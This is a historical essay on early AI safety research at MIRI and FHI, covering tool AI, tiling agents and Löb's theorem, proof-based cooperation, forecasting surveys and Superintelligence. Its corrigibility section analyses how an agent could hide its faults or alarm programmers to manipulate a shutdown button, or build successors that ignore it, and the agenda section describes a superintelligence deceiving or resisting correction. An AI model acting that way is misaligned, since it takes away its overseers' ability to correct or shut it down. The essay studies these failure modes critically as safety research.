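Karnofsky first objected that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if the institute had a formal argument that its machine's goals were good and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked it. Cryptographers have decades of practice, yet they regularly find that a proof of security contains a mistake or proves the wrong thing. The institute would have no such practice, and it could not test its theory before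 relying on it.

Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned what he called "tool AI". Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them for distance and traffic, and shows the user the best one. It does not drive the car, and it is not built to trick anybody into taking its route. A tool, as Karnofsky used the term, calculates which action would produce the most of some quantity, given the data it has, and then explains the calculation. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the two steps can leave out the second. Karnofsky believed that an AGI in tool form would be far safer than an agent, and might even be useful enough to solve the problem of Friendly AI, which would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He complained that the institute had assumed that AGI would be an agent.

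Some of the institute's supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the right response to this danger was security. He also thought the institute's scenario was too specific, because specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

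Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and Yudkowsky published replies. Muehlhauser argued that the first objection depended on the second, because the difficulty of making an AGI Friendly is a reason for more research unless a safer kind of AGI is available. Yudkowsky argued that tools had dangers of their own. A driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check a plan with thousands of steps that only a superintelligence could have devised, so people would have to trust the machine's summary. Both men also thought that judging whether a proposed tool was safe would require expertise in Friendly AI.

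These replies give good reasons to doubt that tool AI would be safe, but they do not justify assuming that AGI must be an agent. Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. The language models of the following decade mostly began as programs that answered questions, and their developers had strong practical reasons for later connecting many of them to other software so that they could act.

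Karnofsky was equally critical of the institute as an organisation. Its staff and supporters seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He found few impressive endorsements, and he thought the staff spent too much time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget, and blamed it on poor hiring or poor financial controls.

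Muehlhauser largely agreed with this part. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered anywhere in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. It had begun to publish a strategic plan and monthly progress reports, which Karnofsky welcomed, although he found few measurable goals in them. The rationality training moved to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality. In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky's criticism did not cause all of these changes, since Muehlhauser had started before it appeared, but they brought the institute's activities closer to its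 stated goal.

The institute now held workshops of several days for mathematicians and hired some of those who did well. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a talk that October between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky's next task was to write down a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and workshops. For most of its history, the institute had lacked a research programme that others could join and judge.

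### The argument for theory before AGI

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, was the institute's first full technical agenda. In it, they gave the institute's reasons for working on mathematics when AGI might be decades away. They started by observing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would therefore have a reason, even without hating anybody, to take resources that people were using and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

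Testing cannot rule this out, because a capable system may find solutions that its designers never considered. Soares and Fallenstein cited an experiment in which a program evolved circuits meant to produce an oscillating signal. One circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board would never have revealed this. Such a surprise from a superintelligence could be catastrophic, so they wanted to understand why a design should work outside the laboratory, as well as see it work inside.

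Their model for this was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by following every line of play through a branching tree and working backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut is trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence. They conceded that much of the work would have to wait for real designs, and chose problems that met four conditions:

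- Researchers could make progress on them immediately.
- Few other people were working on them.
- The results would help to make AI safe in particular, and not merely more capable.
- It would be dangerous to leave them to an AI, as it would be to ask a system that might deceive its programmers how to stop it deceiving them.

The chess analogy is the weakest part of the argument. The rules of chess were complete before Shannon started, but nobody knows whether general intelligence has a compact theory of this kind, or whether engineers would use one if it did. Karnofsky had already compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. The best answer in the agenda is that useful theory might take a long time to develop, so starting after someone has built the machine could be too late.

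Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute also studied past forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions that the institute had collected, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and people had been saying so since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of other people. In 2016, Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

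The failure of old forecasts shows that confidence in any date for AGI was unjustified, but not that AGI was far away. MIRI concluded that its work should be useful whether AGI came in ten years or in a hundred, which was another reason to prefer general theory to work on the AI systems of the day.

### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

A machine that can rewrite its own code, like the seed AI of 2000, must decide whether each new version is safe. If the new version is cleverer, the old one cannot predict exactly what it will do, so it has to trust its successor's way of choosing actions without checking every action in advance. MIRI called agents that can pass on their properties "tiling" agents, because the same pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the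 Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

An agent might act only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. T is a set of axioms and rules of inference, strong enough to include ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. By reading the successor's code, it can establish that if the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is in fact safe, the agent must also assume that what T proves is true. This assumption seems harmless, since the agent relies on T for everything it does.

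Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that T cannot supply this assumption. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. The theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ outright. The proof is short:

1. Gödel's method for making statements refer to themselves gives a statement ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
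2. If T proved ψ, it would also prove that it proves ψ, and from these two together it would prove φ. T can carry out this piece of reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption T also proves □φ → φ. Combining the two gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T has proved ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ as well, and φ follows.

Now suppose that T could prove, for every statement, that if T proves the statement, then it is true. T would then prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so it cannot give the agent the general assurance it needs about its successor.

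An agent can still trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve another one like itself. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of a hundred successors, but each can prove less than the last, whereas self-improvement was meant to make them stronger. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described some ways round the obstacle, including one by Fallenstein that replaces the fixed level with an unspecified number, but they considered these only partial solutions.

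It is less clear whether the obstacle matters in practice. Software engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though Turing showed that no single method can settle such questions for all programs. A real AI might never meet the cases that cause the problem, or it might rely on strong evidence instead of proof. MIRI could reply that small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals, a billion rewrites will corrupt them about a thousand times. This is a good argument for very high standards, but formal proof in a fixed system is only one way to reach them.

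MIRI also tried replacing certain proof with probabilities. A workshop in November 2012 led to a result by Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, and several colleagues. No consistent system of this strength can define truth for its own statements, but they showed that a system can assign probabilities to them and describe those probabilities almost exactly. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025), Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Twelve years later, Demski sketched some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

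### Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Löb's theorem was more helpful in another part of MIRI's work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the standard advice is to defect, and both end up with 1 point instead of 2. Computer programs, unlike people, can read each other's source code before choosing. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied how programs could use this ability in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

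Economists had found one solution in the 1980s, a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a copy of itself with one irrelevant line changed. Another idea is to run the opponent's code and see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

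FairBot avoids both problems by searching for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is much less obvious what happens when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it looks as though both might wait for the other and end up defecting. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, had found that they cooperate. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then runs:

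1. By the definition of the second program, if there is a proof of A then B is true, so □A → B.
2. By the definition of the first, □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, and so by the first two steps both would be true. Hence □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This is exactly the condition in Löb's theorem, so "A and B" has a proof.

Both programs can find this proof, so both cooperate. If each program instead looked for a proof that the other defects, defected if it found one, and cooperated otherwise, both would defect by the same argument. The two FairBots can have different code, and can even be written in different programming languages, because the proof uses only what they do.

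According to the paper, FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3 points. PrudentBot corrects this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass it.

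The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption as an axiom for the second test. Without it, two PrudentBots could not establish that they were safe partners.

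| Points scored by | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a trusting opponent, though it may not seem much of an improvement. They give the example of a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but does not. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. The example works because viruses do not choose their behaviour and few people care about their welfare. Barasz and colleagues accept that if the trusting opponent is a person, concern for that person can change the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

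No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because someone can always write another that rewards the behaviour others punish. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. The limits on practical use are more serious, since each program needs a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code and the search for proofs may take impossibly long. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the main result to programs with limited computing power. The original paper claimed only that such cooperation was possible, and stated explicitly that the result did not carry over directly to people, companies or governments.

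### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Karnofsky had complained that Friendly AI required people to get everything right without a chance to correct mistakes. In October 2014 MIRI's researchers and Armstrong released a paper that assumed mistakes were likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduced the paper's subject, "corrigibility", as a new problem area. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the version for a workshop in Texas the following January, calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off.

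They studied the simplest case, a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it chooses whatever action has the highest expected number. The programmers have one function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
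- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or provoke someone else into pressing it.
- Any new agents or machines that it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it does its normal work as well as possible.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for working if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how large the second reward should be. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers are 50 per cent likely to press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent, for instance by hiding its faults, or raise it to 90 per cent, for instance by behaving alarmingly. Either manipulation takes effort, which reduces the value of its work from 10 points to 9. Its expected scores are then as follows.

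| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth nothing, the agent does best by making a button press unlikely. If it is worth 20, the agent does best by alarming its programmers into pressing the button, and it might do real harm to convince them. It leaves the button alone only when the rewards for shutting down and for normal work are about equal. The programmers cannot set the shutdown reward permanently at 10, because the value of normal work changes. For example, an agent that unexpectedly acquires a fortune has more to lose from being shut down.

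In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had suggested a way to make an AI expect equal value whether or not it is shut down. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosion happened. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction to its shutdown reward. For each action, the correction equals the value the agent would expect from normal work if nobody pressed the button, minus the value it would expect from the shutdown function if somebody did. The agent therefore expects the same total in both cases, whatever it does. It shuts down when told to, and it will not give up any expected value to change the probability of a press.

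Unfortunately, the same correction removes any reason to preserve the button, which violates the fourth condition. For example, an agent might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. One version stops the machines when someone presses the button, and the other ignores the button but works very slightly better. The agent chooses the second, however heavily the shutdown function penalises this, because the correction cancels the penalty.

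The agent also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which leads to a stranger failure. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent considers only the cases without a press, and with the arm in place those are all heads, so it expects 10. It builds the arm, although this has no effect on the coin. In a more realistic setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. Armstrong's later version of indifference avoided the problem with the machinery but still made agents act as if they had false beliefs.

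Soares and colleagues argue that simpler repairs do not work either. Penalising deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside the programmers' definition. Making the agent uncertain about its goals helps only if the programmers have correctly specified how it should learn them. A machine told to find out what gives people inner satisfaction might experiment on them with drugs and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The paper concludes that the shutdown problem was still open.

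The result is negative, but it made a vague worry precise enough for others to work on, which is probably the most useful thing MIRI did before 2015. Some later writers questioned whether all five conditions were necessary. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposed giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. Goldstein argues that such an AI's incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues supposed.

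### The rest of the technical agenda

At the end of 2014, Soares and Fallenstein included all three lines of research in their agenda. They placed tiling under how to reason about agents cleverer than oneself, program cooperation under decision theory, and corrigibility under tolerance of human error. MIRI had made less progress on the agenda's three other topics.

One problem was how an agent should model a world that contains the agent. The best existing theory of learning, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, treats the learner as outside its environment and receiving a stream of data from it. But a real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can damage or alter. A related problem was how to specify the machine's goals. Programmers might ask for as much diamond as possible and define diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine then learned that the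 world consists of quantum fields, it would have to work out what counted as a carbon atom in its new theory.

Another topic was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, but a real computer may have to estimate how likely an answer is when it has no time to finish the calculation. The last topic was value learning. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a machine would have to learn it, and MIRI had only preliminary ideas about how.

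The theorems in this programme do not apply directly to the trained neural networks of 2025 and 2026, which do not choose actions by searching for proofs or maximising a utility function that a programmer wrote. The question behind the shutdown problem, whether a capable system will let people correct it, still applies to them, but researchers have to investigate it mainly by experiment.

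## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2014: from comparing risks to "Superintelligence"

FHI set out to compare many dangers, whereas MIRI worked on one. Nick Bostrom opened FHI in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005, with money from James Martin, a computing consultant and futurist who had endowed a new interdisciplinary school at the university. The school was first named after Martin and later became the Oxford Martin School. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the first researchers, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the school's other institutes worked on specific problems, while FHI looked for long-term questions that cut across them.

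At the opening event, Bostrom named three lines of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very large questions. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* suggests that the work on risks and methods came to dominate. Technological forecasting was part of all three, because most of the dangers and enhancements that interested FHI did not exist yet.

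### Human enhancement, brain emulation and future technology

In the first few years the main subject was human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve people beyond ordinary health. The best-known result was the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2006. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence much above its present level. Bostrom and Ord asked whether the same people also think it would be bad to lower it. Anyone who objects to both is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, their objection most likely comes from a preference for whatever already exists. The test does not prove that enhancement is good, because there may be an explanation. For example, institutions may have adapted to people as they are, or the change itself may be dangerous.

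FHI wound this work down from about 2010. According to Sandberg, the debate had settled into fixed positions, and enhancement looked likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI.

A more radical idea was to copy a whole human brain into software. FHI held a workshop on "whole brain emulation" in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap the following year. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them finely enough to show the connections between nerve cells. Software would then turn the images into a model of every cell and connection, and a computer would run the model. This would require a good understanding of the brain's parts, but not a theory of intelligence.

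The main uncertainty in the roadmap is how much detail the model needs. If a simple description of each cell's electrical pulses is enough, the computer must perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell matters, the figure rises to about 10²², and if the chemistry inside the cell matters too, to about 10²⁵. Supercomputers passed the first figure in 2022, but nobody has emulated a human brain, so computing power was not the only obstacle. Scanning a whole human brain and interpreting the scans remain unsolved problems. Sandberg, who is not a neutral judge, nonetheless thinks that many of the visions of 2007 had become practical by 2023.

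In 2011 FHI gained a sister organisation, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Bostrom directed both from the same offices, and *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), an FHI researcher's notes on a talk with the institute's manager, treats them as one body. The programme's most famous work was a 2013 study of job automation by the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on the skills those occupations require, and applied it to 702 occupations. Those it rated as being at high risk of automation employed 47 per cent of American workers.

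Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, laws and what new work appears. Many people still took the estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would go.

### The 2008 conference and its survey

In July 2008 FHI held a four-day conference in Oxford for people who worked on different dangers, with Yudkowsky among the speakers. It opened with the launch of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Baum's review of the book (2009) gives the editors' threshold for a global catastrophe as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. This is far below an existential catastrophe, so the book could cover wars and earthquakes as well as human extinction.

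*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll of the participants, who gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were as follows.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
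| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

For most causes, the estimates fall steeply from left to right. The figure for a natural pandemic drops by a factor of 1,200 between a million deaths and extinction. The figure for AI only halves, and its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. The participants seem to have thought that any large AI disaster would probably kill everybody, which is close to Shulman's reason for ranking AI above nuclear war. The comparison is rough because each median may come from a different person.

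The numbers deserve little weight, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised readers to treat them with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of biases, such as the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. They did not report how many people answered, and people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are presumably more worried than most. Nanotechnology weapons probably share first place because of who attended, since nobody had come close to building any.

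Bostrom still quoted the 19 per cent figure five years later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, with a caution that the respondents might not be representative. He also cited the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which had assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or 9.5 per cent over a century. But Stern's figure was an assumption for discounting future benefits, so it does not confirm the poll.

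### "Probing the Improbable"

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, also spoke at the conference. CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, and some members of the public feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

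Three FHI researchers explained that year why nobody should take a figure of this kind at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is right. The second is the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks disaster unlikely even then, say one in a thousand. The sum is:

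(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. Mistakes can also lie in the model or in the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated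 that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His error was in the theory, since nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

Their main test case was an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York. The fear was that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, yet the Moon and stars are still there. From this they derived, in about 30 steps, a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the limit they had derived.

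In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, any observers would be living on one that had escaped. They corrected the argument by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were usually destroyed early, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. By then the collider had been running for five years on the strength of the flawed argument. The corrected argument limited the risk to less than 10⁻¹² a year, which was below the old limit, so the mistake had not hidden a danger.

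For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of expected deaths society might accept. A disaster would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought that assuming so low a figure required a further argument.

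I find this hard to accept as it stands. 

A physicist might well give that answer, because a flaw in a safety argument only returns the estimate to what it would have been without the argument. The flaw is not itself evidence of danger. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion, the total in the worked example stays at about one in a billion. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows how to estimate. Their argument still supports the more modest conclusion that no single chain of reasoning can justify a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰.

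They also answered three objections of their own:

- Doubt about an argument might lower the risk as easily as raise it. This is true in general, but an estimate that is already close to zero has almost no room to fall.
- The method might forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They replied that without any plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no likelier to end the world than not dropping it.
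- Their own paper might be wrong. Even with a 90 per cent chance of that, the one in a billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

The practical remedy is to have several independent arguments. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings had supplied three for the new collider. First, black holes of this kind should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Third, if both arguments failed, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

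The correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny. An adjustment that doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent raises a risk of 10 per cent to only 10.001 per cent. The correction therefore has little bearing on AI, where, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people claim for a disaster are far from tiny.

### The priority of existential risk

Bostrom's 2013 paper also contains a calculation that became central to the case for funding such work. He took 10¹⁶ future lives and multiplied them by a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Such a reduction would be worth 10⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. This is his main argument for "maxipok", his rule of putting the avoidance of existential catastrophe first.

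The multiplication is correct, but one of its inputs is an effect that nobody can measure. *Probing the Improbable* gives good reason to distrust any claim to know that a project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ rather than raising it by the same amount. The rule is more persuasive when the risk is large and someone can explain how a project would reduce it.

Bostrom also proposed a different idea of sustainability. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or in space indefinitely, but it cannot stop in mid-air. He thought humanity might be like the rocket in mid-air, so a safe route through technological change was a better aim than a permanent standstill. The comparison assumes that the dangers decline once technology is mature, which is not well established.

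The institute's main attempt to influence policy before 2015 was a short report, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, which Beckstead, Bostrom, Ord and four others published in 2014. It names synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and AI as possible sources of global catastrophe. Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies might eventually be obtained by small groups. The report explains that governments would do too little because protection benefits every country, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others, and because the people with most to gain are too young to vote or not yet born. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, told Beckstead that the report had been well received and shared within the British government. He gave no example of a decision it had changed, and Beckstead warned that he was interviewing a colleague.

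### The turn to AI and the survey of experts

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and eventually became a book of its own. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where some participants read an early manuscript of the book and Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, gave a talk. The institute then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on the technical side of AI safety.

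To find out what specialists thought, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of a bad outcome | Of which extremely bad |
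|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

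Across all groups, the median year for a 10 per cent chance of such a machine was 2022, and for a 90 per cent chance it was 2075. Respondents gave a median chance of 10 per cent that superintelligence would follow within two years. "Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

People usually quote the last row, but it is the least useful because 42 per cent of the answers came from AGI conference participants, who had a particular interest in the subject. The most cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence ten years later and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent instead of 18. Even 8 per cent is a remarkable estimate for senior scientists to give about the results of their own field. The median dates are also slightly too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out those who answered "never", about 4 per cent of respondents on the question about a 50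 per cent chance.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If other sceptics did the same, the results would lean towards early dates. Müller and Bostrom therefore picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Two of them expected the machine earlier than their group did, but three answers are too few to show whether the missing replies skewed the results.

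The respondents underestimated artificial neural networks, the method behind almost all the later progress. When asked which approaches would contribute most, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and only 40 per cent chose neural networks. In the AGI group, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts differ by almost 70 years, so the wording matters at least as much as the opinions. On average, the researchers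 gave a 9 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, close to what the most cited authors had said a decade earlier.

### The argument of "Superintelligence": goals and intelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. Its central claim is that the first superintelligence could gain control of humanity's future, and that by default the result might well be catastrophic. The argument starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine could excel at all of these and still have making more paperclips as its only final goal.

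Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. If so, a machine that reasoned better than people would also behave better. Bostrom can answer that the machine might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it. A critic may refuse to call such a machine rational, but that would not make it any worse at pursuing a goal such as making paperclips, or any less dangerous.

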